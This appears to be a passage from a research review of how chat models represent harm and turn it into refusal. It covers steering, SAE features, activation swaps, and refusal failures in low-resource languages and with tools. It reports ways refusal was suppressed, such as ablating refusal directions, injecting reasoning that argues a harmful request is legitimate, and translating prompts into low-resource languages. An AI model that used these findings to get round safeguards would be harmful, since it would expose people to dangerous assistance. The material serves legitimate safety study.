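The order of the 11 categories was nearly the same in every model, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

Park and colleagues did not test random directions here, which is a weakness given how many answers random vectors flipped in Llama 3.1 8B. But the category parts serve as controls for one another. Within each model, all 11 had the same length at a given layer, so if any vector of that length were enough to disrupt the answer, the fraud part should have worked about as well as the hate part. The consistent order across three models is also hard to attribute to random disruption. However, this consistency does not rule out that some category parts just make "Certainly" more likely, because Park and colleagues never reversed the question.

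Without the harm question, the category parts could also make models refuse harmless requests, but the effect varied more between models (rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.80). Adult content caused the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but ranked only fifth in Llama. A kind of harm can also strongly affect a model's answer about harm but have little influence on whether it helps. In Qwen, the part for hate, harassment and violence raised "Certainly" answers by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals in only 1.0% of cases. The part for illegal activity raised "Certainly" answers by just 5.1 points but caused refusals in 7.1% of cases.

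All these tests rescaled the category parts to a fixed fraction of the general direction's length, 0.25 in Gemma and Llama and 0.6 in Qwen. They show what a category part can do at that strength, but not how large that part is in an actual harmful request.

### From the category part back to general harm

Park and colleagues also added a category part to a harmless request at one layer, only at the request-end token, and measured the change in cosine between the activation and the general harm direction at each later layer. For comparison, they added five random directions, also at right angles to the general direction. Most category parts raised the later cosine more than the random directions did, and the rise was usually largest when the part was added in the middle to later layers. The rise grew with the strength of the addition, which ranged from 20% to 60% of the activation's length.

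A category part can therefore have no general component where it enters and still produce one further on. The pattern also suggests something about how later layers work. Since the general direction is roughly the average of the category directions, the category parts roughly cancel one another, as (0, 2) and (0, −2) do in the example. If later layers were linear, their effects on the general signal would cancel too, and some category parts would have to lower it as others raised it. It is more likely that later layers respond to several different category signals by increasing the same general one. An MLP could do this with a rule such as

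general harm later = first coordinate + ½ |second coordinate|

Adding either (0, 2) or (0, −2) to a harmless request would then raise the later signal by 1. This is an inference from the averages, and the largest additions may have pushed activations well outside their normal range. But separate signals in earlier layers that partly merge into a common one could reconcile the two pictures of harm.

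### Separate features in a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders also find separate features for different kinds of harm. One example comes from a reward model, which scores replies so that another model can learn to produce better ones. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the score directly from SAE features:

reward = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

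Here each z is measured at the end of the combined request and reply, and each w is a weight learned from human preferences. One feature, labelled "Violence and crime", has a weight of −0.000576, so an activation of 100 would lower the reward by 0.0576. Features for instructions to commit illegal acts, harmful advice, and the risks of getting caught also have negative weights, from −0.000546 to −0.000885. The weights alone don't show which feature matters most, because that also depends on how active each one tends to be.

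This reward model thus penalises several kinds of harmful content separately, without needing one feature for harm as a whole. But its features do not match their labels exactly. GPT-4o labelled each feature from passages that activated it, and some passages for "Violence and crime" were about cultural references or safety equipment. That feature also responds to the content of a reply, so it is not direct evidence of how a chat model perceives a request.

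Other SAEs divide harm even more finely. *ConceptGuard* (2025) assigned 131 features to illegal and dangerous activities, 87 to hate speech and discrimination, and 74 to privacy and data security, with some features in more than one group. Such counts depend on the size of the dictionary and the labelling method, so they don't measure how many kinds of harm a model distinguishes. *SAFER* (2025) mapped the dictionary directions for several reward models in two dimensions and found that safety-related features lay close together. This could reflect a shared component, although flattening thousands of dimensions into two can make clusters look tighter than they are.

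SAE features also show what a difference in means adds up to. Leaving aside the SAE's reconstruction error, the harm direction is

r = Δ₁d₁ + Δ₂d₂ + …

where Δ is how much more active a feature is, on average, on the harmful prompts than on the harmless ones. A violence feature and a fraud feature both contribute to r, in proportion to how often and how strongly the prompts activate them. One direction can therefore come from dozens of features, none of which stands for harm in general.

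### What "the harm direction" names

The mix of harmful prompts determines the general direction and therefore what counts as category-specific. The table uses the earlier example, in which the violence direction is (4, 2) and the fraud direction is (4, −2).

| Share of violent requests | General direction | Category part of violence | Category part of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | (4, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, −2) |
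| 75% | (4, 1) | (−0.24, 0.94) | (0.71, −2.82) |

The model is the same in both rows. With more violent requests in the set, the general direction includes much of what was specific to violence, and fraud's category part now appears three times as long.

The choice of categories may have influenced the ranking that Park and colleagues found. Their general set was balanced across the CatQA categories, but several of those categories overlap. Fraud, economic harm, illegal activity, malware and privacy violation all involve theft, deception or computer crime. The general direction could therefore already contain most of what makes fraud harmful, leaving little except the topic in fraud's category part. Hate and adult content overlap with fewer of the other categories.

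Different kinds of harm probably share a common component, since one category's direction can change the model's judgement of another, and most category-specific parts strengthen the general signal in later layers. This component isn't simply moral disapproval. Reblitz-Richardson found that the harm direction in GPT-OSS 20B lay mostly outside the subspace for moral judgement, though the overlap was larger in OLMo 3. But a harm direction from one prompt set is better understood as a weighted average over the kinds of harm in that set, and the evidence doesn't support treating it as the model's single harm variable. A low reading may mean only that a request involves a kind of harm that the set hardly covered.

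## How perceived harm leads to refusal

A model could represent a request as harmful without this affecting its reply, so researchers have to test the link separately. Strengthening a harm signal often makes a model refuse, and suppressing one weakens the refusal signal later in the model's computation. The strength of the link varies widely between models, and even between studies of closely related models. The most detailed test used OLMo-3 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, and found that the harm direction accounted for only about a third of the effect on the refusal signal.

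### Features upstream of the refusal direction

To trace refusal backwards, researchers need a number that stands for it. One choice is R, the projection of the activation at the reply-start token onto the refusal direction. The gradient of R with respect to an earlier vector is the direction in which a small change to that vector raises R fastest. If ∇R(t) is the gradient at token t and d is the dictionary direction of an SAE feature, then

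score of the feature = sum over prompt tokens of d·∇R(t)

estimates how much R would rise for each unit of the feature added at every token.

An experiment on Gemma 2 2B ranked features at layer 5 by this score, with R taken at layer 15. It used three handwritten prompts that the model answered but was close to refusing. The prompts were requests for a strategy for hugging a person, a way to test a new bacterium in the lab, and a way to get a client to pay for a service. The top features matched a harmful reading of each prompt, such as sexual content for the hug, infectious disease for the bacterium, and scams for the payment. For the hug, the features with the most negative scores related to greetings and farewells, which match a harmless reading.

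Adding one of the top features to the prompt's tokens made the model refuse, and the reason it gave matched the feature. With "infectious disease" added, it declined because the experiment might create a dangerous pathogen. The experimenters stopped steering before the model wrote its reply, so they weren't directly pushing it towards those words. The stated reason is still weak evidence of what caused the refusal, as with Gemma 7B's refusal to discuss yoga. The experimenters also chose prompts that the model was close to refusing, and they expect less interpretable features on other prompts.

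The experiment did not show whether such features act through later refusal features or affect the reply in some other way. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) studied this question in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. They searched for features that affect refusal in each of seven CatQA categories, starting from the ten features per layer whose directions were closest to the refusal direction. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama were found for all seven categories. They treat these as refusal features and the remaining, more category-specific ones as harm features.

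Suppressing the refusal features led to many more harmful answers than suppressing the harm features, which had little effect in Llama. Harm features may still matter, because Yeo and colleagues held the refusal features at their original values while suppressing the harm features. If harm features work by activating refusal features, holding the refusal features fixed would block that influence, so we should expect a small effect. Suppressing the harm features had a larger effect in Gemma, which suggests that some of them also influence refusal in another way.

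They then multiplied the activations of the harm features by −3, let the refusal features change in response, and measured them at the template tokens, where they are most active.

| Model | Features changed | Fall in refusal features | Fall in probability of "I" as first word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Harm features | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Random features | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harm features | 0.51 | 0.37 |
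| Llama 3.1 8B | Random features | 0.19 | 0.04 |

This is good evidence that the harm features can influence the refusal features, but the figures probably overstate how much refusal normally depends on the harm features. Multiplying an SAE activation by −3 takes it from z to −3z, which is four times the change that removing the feature would make. It also makes the activation negative, which SAE activations normally never are.

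The random control is also weaker than it looks. The random set was 100 times larger, but most SAE features are inactive on any given prompt, and an activation of zero stays zero when multiplied by −3. The search considered only features close to the refusal direction, so suppressing the harm features also subtracts some of that direction. A stricter control would use active features that are equally close to the refusal direction but unrelated to harm.

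### Causing refusal by adding harm

Zhao and colleagues also tested the link by adding their harm direction to every token of harmless requests. In Llama 3 8B, adding it at layer 9 made the model refuse 94% of them, compared with 100% for the refusal direction at layer 11. In Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 7B, the harm direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction, even at the best layer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models base refusal on the harm signal, but that this signal is sometimes not enough to make them refuse.

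Qwen2 is the most informative case, because the same direction did change its answers in the reply inversion test. The category part for hate showed a similar gap in Qwen2.5 7B.

One explanation is that many harmless requests are far from the point where a model would refuse. As with trigger words, the same push has less effect on these requests than on borderline ones. An increase of 2 in the log-odds would raise a 50% chance of refusal to 88%, but a 0.1% chance to only 0.7%. This may be why the experiment on upstream features worked with borderline prompts. The strength of the push could also explain some of the variation between models, since Zhao and colleagues added each harm direction at its natural length, which may not push every model equally hard.

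### The ambiguous-prompt test

Wu and colleagues used 100 prompts with both a harmless and a harmful reading, so that a change of interpretation could show up in the reply. Half asked for a narrative and half for instructions. One of the instruction prompts asked how to silence someone, which Llama 3.1 8B normally interpreted as how to politely ask a person to speak more quietly.

They steered along their recognition axis, which they had extracted with the main refusal heads turned off. They set the strength with the probe that defines the axis, whose estimate of harm is p = σ(w·x + b). To bring p up to a chosen target, they added αw to the activation, where

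α = (log-odds of the target − (w·x + b)) / ‖w‖²

For example, if the current log-odds are −3, the target is 95% (log-odds of 2.94) and w has length 2, then α is 5.94 / 4, or about 1.5. The method calculates α separately for each activation, but the same p in two models may not correspond to the same amount of perceived harm.

Wu and colleagues then counted the replies that reflected a harmful interpretation. The table converts their percentages to numbers of prompts.

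| Model | Harmful interpretations before steering | After steering | Refused | Wrote harmful or dark content with a warning | Wrote it without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8 | 96 | 90 | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 27 | 74 | 69 | 2 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 42 | 4 | 38 | 0 |

When the models interpreted a prompt as harmful after steering, Qwen refused 93.8% of the time and Mistral 93.2%, but Llama only 9.5%. Wu and colleagues describe Llama's behaviour as "knowing without acting". Much of it may simply reflect that a model shouldn't necessarily refuse to write a dark story. In one example, a story about a beagle barking at raccoons became one about a snarling beast that lunges at someone. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such prompts break no rule, and in their examples Llama did refuse when a request for instructions took on a harmful meaning. Reporting the results separately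 for narratives and instructions would show how often Llama failed to refuse when it should have.

Wu and colleagues counted every refusal as a harmful interpretation, so the Qwen and Mistral counts would have been the same if steering had triggered refusals directly, without changing how the model understood the prompt. Of Qwen's 96 harmful interpretations, 90 were refusals.

The results for the execution axis, which is meant to capture refusal itself, add to this doubt. Adding this axis to the models' activations on harmless Alpaca requests made Llama refuse 96% of them but Qwen only 18%. So in Qwen, the supposed recognition axis triggered refusal more strongly than the execution axis did, although the two tests used different prompts.

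When Wu and colleagues turned off the main refusal heads, harmful requests drew no refusals, even with the recognition axis added at up to 20 times its base strength. They take this as evidence that recognition and refusal are separate mechanisms. The test shows that harm recognition cannot cause refusal without those heads. It doesn't rule out a strong causal link when they are on, because turning them off would break any link that runs through them.

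The two steering studies also found the stronger link in different model families. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, Llama 3 refused far more than Qwen2, but in those of Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5 refused far more than Llama 3.1. The difference could come from the model versions, the prompts or how each team extracted its direction, so neither result should be generalized to a whole model family.

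### Swapping content between matched requests

Steering adds an artificial vector, which may push activations outside their normal range. Reblitz-Richardson reduced this risk by swapping activations between two similarly worded requests. For example, one request might ask for help embezzling from an employer, and the other for help managing the employer's money honestly.

The experiment replaced part of one request's activation in OLMo-3 7B with the corresponding part from its partner:

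new x = x(A) + P(x(B) − x(A))

Here P keeps only the part of the difference that lies in a chosen subspace, which is a set of directions and their combinations. At the template token where the model settles on its reply, Reblitz-Richardson then measured the change in projection onto the refusal direction and onto a judgement direction. The judgement direction was computed from cases where the model was about to morally approve or disapprove of something.

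The subspace came from contrasts between morally loaded and neutral text, with its directions ordered by how much the contrasts varied along them. Reblitz-Richardson widened it from 1 direction to 16 and calculated

transfer = change from swapping the subspace / change from swapping everything

Widening the subspace adds moral content beyond harm, which helps test whether refusal depends on harm alone or on moral content in general. If it depends on harm alone, its transfer should level off once the subspace contains the harm part; otherwise, its transfer should keep rising.

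To illustrate the difference, suppose two requests differ by 1 in harm, 1 in other moral content and 1 in everything else. Suppose also that the refusal projection equals harm plus three times everything else, and the judgement projection equals the sum of all three.

| Content swapped | Change in refusal | Refusal transfer | Change in judgement | Judgement transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.33 |
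| Harm and other moral content | 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Everything | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The results for OLMo-3, with 42 pairs for the refusal measure, had a similar shape:

| Directions swapped | Refusal transfer | Judgement transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

Swapping only the harm direction gave a refusal transfer of 0.33, while swapping random directions gave almost none. Refusal levelled off near the value for harm alone, while judgement kept rising. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 follows harm and that moral judgement follows broader moral content.

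The evidence for the contrast is stronger than the evidence that harm is the main cause of refusal. The harm direction reproduced only a third of the full swap's effect on refusal. The rest might come partly from kinds of harm that a single direction misses, or from differences in subject and wording between the paired requests.

The contrast is also uncertain. A related estimate of the gap between judgement and refusal was 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39, and Reblitz-Richardson calculates that settling it would take about 140 pairs. The 19 pairs added in the second run were inconclusive on their own. The dependence on moral content was also not limited to harm. After the harm direction was removed from the moral subspace, swapping the rest still moved refusal about half as much as swapping the whole subspace, although this effect was close to the limit of what the experiment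 could detect.

An ablation experiment complicates the separation further. OLMo-3 refused 62 of 100 harmful requests. Ablating the judgement direction at layer 16 raised this to 74, while ablating any of five random directions changed nothing. Moral judgement, or something that shares its direction, can apparently reduce refusals. Ablating the refusal direction at the same layer also raised the total, to 78. The model refused 33 requests it had answered before and answered 17 it had refused. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from the model's weights, refusals on another set fell from 25% to zero. Removing a direction at one layer can evidently have different effects from removing it throughout the network.

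### How the refusal signal reaches the reply

Reblitz-Richardson also measured how much each attention head in OLMo-3 adds to the refusal signal before the reply, because the interchange experiment doesn't identify which parts of the model turn harm into refusal. The strongest head contributed 11.7% of the refusal-specific total across heads, the top ten contributed 45%, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. The MLPs supplied 38% of everything written along the refusal direction at that position.

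None of the ten strongest heads simply copied the harm direction from the request. The content they took in had cosines of only 0.03 to 0.26 with that direction, and it was no more closely aligned with moral content. This fits an explanation in which many components each respond to some mixture of features, which may be why the harm direction alone reproduces so little of the full swap's effect. It is hard to reconcile with a single switch that detects harm and turns on refusal.

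### Different results in other models

Reblitz-Richardson repeated the interchange experiment on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The table gives the transfer for each model. The judgement figure for Qwen is calculated from the reported gap of 0.12.

| Model | Refusal, moral subspace | Refusal, harm direction only | Judgement, moral subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
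| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

In Llama, refusal depended on broad moral content about as much as judgement did. Ablating its refusal direction also reduced its accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while random ablations left it at about 75%. The Llama measurement comes from layer 12, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the choice of layer left the researcher some freedom. Qwen's refusal depended on more than the harm direction, but 19 pairs were too few to determine whether it depended on moral content as broadly as judgement did.

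These results weaken one explanation of the ambiguous-prompt test, that Llama 3.1 perceives harm but does not act on it. If its refusals depend on broad moral content, steering with a vector that carries only harm may not be enough to cause them. A direct test would be to steer Llama along several moral directions at once and check whether it refuses more of the ambiguous requests for instructions.

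In GPT-OSS 20B, refusal can also depend on a judgement of harm that the model forms in its written reasoning, after the request ends. When Reblitz-Richardson started this reasoning with a passage arguing that a harmless request would assist a harmful act, the model refused in all seven cases. With passages arguing that a harmful request was legitimate, the model answered 6 of 10 requests it had otherwise refused, and 5 of 10 when the test was repeated.

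There was no interchange experiment for GPT-OSS, so the evidence that its refusal signal depends on harm is only correlational. In the model's reasoning, the refusal direction had a cosine of 0.49 with the harm direction, but only 0.13 with moral content from which harm had been removed. The written arguments also shifted the activations along the refusal direction, but the shift was as large along about one in five random directions, so the mechanism behind the change in behaviour is less clear than the change itself.

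### Where the refusal direction comes from

Ai2 publishes checkpoints, or saved copies, of OLMo-3 from many stages of training. Reblitz-Richardson used them to test whether the refusal direction exists before a model learns to refuse. The base model, which has only learned to predict text, rarely refuses, so Reblitz-Richardson contrasted its activations on harmful and harmless requests and compared the resulting precursor with the refusal direction of the finished chat model.

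The cosine between the precursor and the later refusal direction was 0.155. This is more than twice the 95th percentile for unrelated directions with a similar spread (0.070), so the precursor is probably real. But it accounts for only 2.4% of the refusal direction's squared length. Noise doesn't explain the low figure, since directions computed from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly. Over 13 checkpoints late in pretraining, the precursor settled into its final form, but its cosine with the later refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

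The subspace for moral content, by contrast, had almost reached its final pretraining form by the end of that stage, with a cosine of 0.999. Fine-tuning on example replies then rotated it by about 40 degrees, to a cosine of 0.757, and later training left it nearly unchanged. The fairest comparison covers the change from the base model to the chat model, where the cosine was 0.757 for moral content and 0.155 for the precursor of refusal. Moral representations therefore changed much less during post-training than the precursor of refusal did.

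Reblitz-Richardson infers that post-training builds the refusal direction largely from scratch. This is plausible, but taking the direction from a template token could exaggerate the change, because post-training gives these tokens a role they hardly have in a base model. A base model might represent harm well at the end of the request but carry little of that information forward to a token it has never learned to use.

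The result is therefore better evidence about where the refusal signal comes from than about where harm perception comes from. Comparing the harm direction at the last token of the request before and after post-training would help separate the two. If the harm direction stayed stable while the refusal direction changed, post-training would mainly be teaching the model to act on a distinction it already had. If both changed, post-training would also be altering how the model perceives harm.

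### How the angle changes with depth

Published accounts conflict on how the similarity between the harm and refusal directions changes across layers, though one might expect a consistent trend if harm causes refusal. Wu and colleagues found a cosine of about −0.9 in early layers, which moved towards zero in later ones. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B the cosine peaked near layer 12 and then fell. Both studies included Llama 3.1 8B and found little alignment in the late layers, so they disagree mainly about the earlier layers.

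| Study | Harm direction | Refusal direction | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Probe on activations with refusal heads off | Probe on the change those heads make | About −0.9 early, near zero late |
| Chua and colleagues | Difference in means at the request-end token | Difference in means at a template token after the request | Highest near layer 12, low late |

The method of Wu and colleagues could itself produce a negative cosine. Let D(on) be the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts with the heads on, and D(off) the same difference with them off. If the probes behave roughly like differences in means, then

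recognition axis ≈ D(off)

execution axis ≈ D(on) − D(off)

The execution axis is D(on) − D(off), so it contains the recognition axis, D(off), with a minus sign. Suppose that in an early layer D(off) is (2, 0) and D(on) is (1.8, 0.1), so the heads have little effect. The execution axis is then (−0.2, 0.1), and its cosine with the recognition axis is −0.89, even though D(on) and D(off) have a cosine of 0.998. In a later layer where the heads add a substantial new component, D(on) might be (2, 3) while D(off) is still (2, 0). The execution axis would then be (0, 3), and its cosine with the recognition axis would be zero.

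Wu and colleagues interpret the early negative values as a reflex in which recognising harm suppresses generation. The calculation doesn't rule this out, but it shows that turning off the heads could give the same cosine even if it changed D only slightly. Reporting the length of D(on) − D(off) at each layer would help, because a reflex strong enough to matter should produce a larger change.

The method of Chua and colleagues can instead raise the cosine. They computed both directions from the same 300 AdvBench prompts and 300 harmless prompts from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. Any difference between these collections, including style and subject, can appear in both directions and make them more alike. The cosine could peak in the middle layers because attention has by then carried much of the request's content to the template token. In later layers, the vector at that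 token may reflect the upcoming reply more than the request, which would lower the cosine again.

An experiment by Reblitz-Richardson on the same model fits this sequence. At layer 16, swapping in harmful content strengthened the refusal signal, but swapping it out did not reliably weaken the signal. Swapping it out still had a consistent effect below layer 15. Refusal in Llama 3.1 may therefore start to become fixed in the middle of the network, after which removing the harmful content no longer reliably weakens it. The layers match reasonably well, though a change in cosine does not by itself show that information moved from one token to another.

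Harm and refusal can be causally linked even when their directions are nearly at right angles, because later layers can turn one vector into another at right angles to it. At the template token before the reply, the cosine between the refusal and judgement directions was only 0.08 in Llama, compared with 0.10 in OLMo-3 and 0.32 in Qwen2.5. Yet Llama was the model in which ablating refusal damaged moral judgement, and in which refusal depended most on moral content.

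### Several directions for refusal

A model may refuse a request because it is harmful, but also because it lacks detail, requires an ability the model doesn't have, or treats the model as a person with a body. Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, using at least 32 prompts per category that called for refusal. Most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were almost at right angles.

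Steering along any of the directions raised the refusal rate about equally, but the replies ranged from citing a policy to asking for more information. The differences were larger with ablation, where removing the direction for safety refusals almost eliminated both safety refusals and over-refusal. The refusal rate remained at roughly 30–50% for requests that were incomplete, unanswerable, beyond the model's abilities or based on treating the model as human.

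Overlap between refusal directions could explain why they look interchangeable under steering but distinct under ablation. Suppose two directions have a cosine of 0.5. Adding 100 units of one also adds 50 units along the other, which may be enough to cause a refusal. But ablating the first removes a quarter of the second's squared length, which leaves 87% of its length. Joad and colleagues also chose steering strengths that produced refusals at least 90% of the time, which left little room for refusal rates to differ between directions.

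Their SAE analysis also suggests the same mix of shared and separate parts. Some features were active across many kinds of refusal, while a long tail of others was specific to particular kinds. Perceived harm and missing information may each activate the shared features through their own more specific ones. When Joad and colleagues ablated a direction computed from all 11 categories, refusal was broadly suppressed, which supports the idea of a shared part.

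An active shared feature may show only that the model is about to refuse, not that it perceives harm. Joad and colleagues measured the SAE features at a token just before the reply, and they leave open which features respond to the request and which prepare the answer. Measuring the same features at the end of the request, for both harmful requests and harmless ones that lack information, would show which features are part of harm perception.

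## When a model registers harm but does not refuse

A model may answer a harmful request because it hardly perceives the harm, or because it perceives the harm but this doesn't lead to a refusal. The reply looks the same either way. To keep the two apart, suppose that a model refuses whenever

aH > θ

where H is the strength of the harm signal, a is how strongly later layers respond to it, and θ is the threshold for refusing. If H falls, perception has weakened. If a falls or θ rises, the conversion of perceived harm into refusal has weakened.

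Steering can't distinguish these cases, because adding enough of a harm direction makes up for a low H, a low a or a high θ. Comparing refusal rates at equal values of H is more informative, if H means the same thing in both situations.

### Refusal in 23 languages

Chat models often refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in a less common language. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested whether weak harm perception explains this. They sorted 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web text. Ten high-resource languages, such as English and Polish, each had more than 1%, and seven medium-resource languages, such as Arabic and Hindi, each had 0.1–1%. The six low-resource languages were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. They tested each language with 572 harmful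 prompts from AdvBench and two other collections, and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca, using Google Translate for the translations.

| Model | Harmful refused, high-resource | Harmful refused, medium-resource | Harmful refused, low-resource | Harmless refused, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |

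GPT-4o-mini classified the replies, and its labels matched human labels on 92.5% of 600 replies in low-resource languages. Most of its errors were answers mislabeled as refusals, so the true refusal rates may be even lower.

Aziz and colleagues then averaged the final-token activations for harmful prompts in the ten high-resource languages and subtracted the average for harmless ones, which gave a single direction. Ablating this direction reduced refusal of harmful high-resource prompts to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models. They projected prompts in every language onto the direction and calculated the AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is chance). The AUC was above 0.85 for most languages and far above chance even for the lowest-scoring ones, including some in which the models rarely refused.

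### Harm scores that keep their order but fall

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, but a model with a fixed threshold responds to their size. In this invented example, the threshold is 6.

| Language | Harmful scores | Harmless scores | AUC | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | all |
| Low-resource | 3, 4, 5 | −1, 0, 1 | 1 | none |

Aziz and colleagues found this kind of shift. In all three models, harmful prompts scored lower on average in the low-resource languages. Adding the harm direction restored refusal in many cases, but a larger addition was needed in these languages. By the rule above, H had fallen, so the paper's title overstates its result. The models still ranked prompts by harm, but the signal was weaker on the scale that seems to matter for refusal.

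Aziz and colleagues also tested how much of the failure a weaker signal can explain. They trained a small classifier on the activations, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language alongside the high-resource data. When the classifier labelled a prompt harmful, they added enough of the harm direction to move a low harmless score into the upper part of the high-resource harmful range, and when it labelled a prompt harmless, they ablated the direction. The table shows the results for the harmful prompts.

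| Model | Labelled harmful, refused | Labelled harmful, not refused | Labelled harmless, refused | Labelled harmless, not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.2% | 25.3% | 3.4% | 12.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.7% | 26.2% | 6.3% | 25.9% |

In Gemma, strengthening the signal was almost always enough to produce refusal. Qwen and Llama still did not refuse about a quarter of the harmful prompts after the signal was added. Either the conversion of the signal into refusal had also weakened, or refusal in these languages depends on something that the added direction does not contain. Qwen in Amharic was the most extreme case. Without intervention, it refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones. The classifier labelled 83.6% of the harmful prompts correctly, but Qwen still did not refuse 52.1% of all harmful prompts after the addition.

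Qwen may barely understand Amharic. The three models scored between 23% and 35% on a multiple-choice knowledge test in four of the low-resource languages, where guessing gives 25%. A reply that isn't a refusal may therefore still be useless. Poor comprehension would also make it less clear what the harm score measures. AdvBench and Alpaca differ in subject and style, and some of that difference survives translation, so a model could register the difference with little grasp of what the user wants.

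### A harm signal that fades before the output

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) studied the same problem in Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The study used 100 harmful requests, each with a harmless twin, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. At layer 11 of 18, the English harm direction had a cosine of about 0.90 with the harm directions for the Indian languages. But the average difference between harmful and harmless requests was 1.5 to 1.7 times as large in English, so harm perception was shared across languages but stronger in English.

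Kompella and Mahajan also compared activations from refusals with activations from answers. The difference between the two was small in early layers and grew to a length of 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18. Its cosine with the harm direction never exceeded 0.10 in absolute value. They conclude that the model detects harm in its middle layers and encodes refusal later, along a nearly orthogonal direction.

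To test whether detecting harm directly causes refusal, they added the harm direction at layer 10 during a single pass through the network, then used the logit lens to read the log-probability of a refusal word at later layers.

| Layer | Without the addition | With the addition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −6.05 | −4.35 | +1.70 |
| 12 | −10.60 | −8.98 | +1.62 |
| 14 | −17.51 | −16.89 | +0.62 |
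| 18 | −38.39 | −39.70 | −1.31 |

Adding a vector along the harm direction made the refusal word 5.5 times as probable at layer 10, but the gain had vanished by the output. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, the extra vector doesn't simply disappear, but its share of the total can shrink. If the activation grows fivefold, a vector that was a quarter of its length becomes a twentieth, and normalisation reduces its effect on the scores accordingly. The late changes that produce a refusal are also nearly at right angles to the harm direction, so the extra vector contributes almost nothing to them directly. It could lead to a refusal only by causing later layers to make those changes, which apparently didn't happen within one pass.

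When Kompella and Mahajan instead added the direction again at every generated token, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered (95% interval: 50% to 78%). It refused only 4% of harmless requests, and a random direction of the same length produced refusals in about 13% of the harmful cases. They infer that refusal develops during generation. Plausibly, each steered token influences the reasoning that follows, which the model then reads as it continues.

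The single-pass test may have been a poor way to detect such an influence. A log-probability of −38 means the refusal word had practically no chance of coming next, with or without the addition, perhaps because the model was about to write its reasoning. Kompella and Mahajan say their account may not apply to models that don't write out their reasoning. In Llama 3 8B, Zhao and colleagues caused refusals by adding a harm direction only to the tokens of the request, so repeated addition isn't always necessary.

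Sarvam's last layer provides better evidence of a conversion failure. The layer's feed-forward part pushed towards refusal, while its attention step pushed against refusal almost as strongly. Halving the attention step's output made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had answered, and only one of 35 harmless ones. This change doesn't strengthen the harm signal from earlier layers, so the result suggests that the model was often close to refusing and that a later step prevented it from doing so.

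Kompella and Mahajan also looked for the source of the difference between languages. Sarvam is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. The experts most strongly associated with harm overlapped considerably between English and the Indian languages at layer 11, but no more than expected by chance at layer 18. This could explain why a shared harm signal leads to refusal in one language and not another. It could also mean that the experts in the last layer have no stable association with harm.

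### A higher threshold when tools are available

Refusal can fail even when the request's language stays the same, for instance when the model can act through tools such as email or a database. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same harmful requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark of tasks for models with tools. The models had no tools in the first condition. In the second, they could see the relevant tools but were told to answer in prose. In the third, they were told to use the tools. The last two columns give the AUC of a harm direction computed from the conversations without tools.

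| Model | Refused, no tools | Refused, tools visible | Refused, told to use tools | AUC, no tools | AUC, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1% | 74.4% | 53.7% | 0.943 | 0.896 |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 73.0% | 29.5% | 0.944 | 0.913 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% | 0.947 | 0.809 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 64.2% | 60.7% | 0.937 | 0.894 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5% | 53.5% | 45.4% | 0.930 | 0.867 |
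| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 85.0% | 78.0% | 0.911 | 0.825 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 79.1% | 67.3% | 0.917 | 0.879 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 99.8% | 82.6% | 79.4% | 0.811 | 0.758 |

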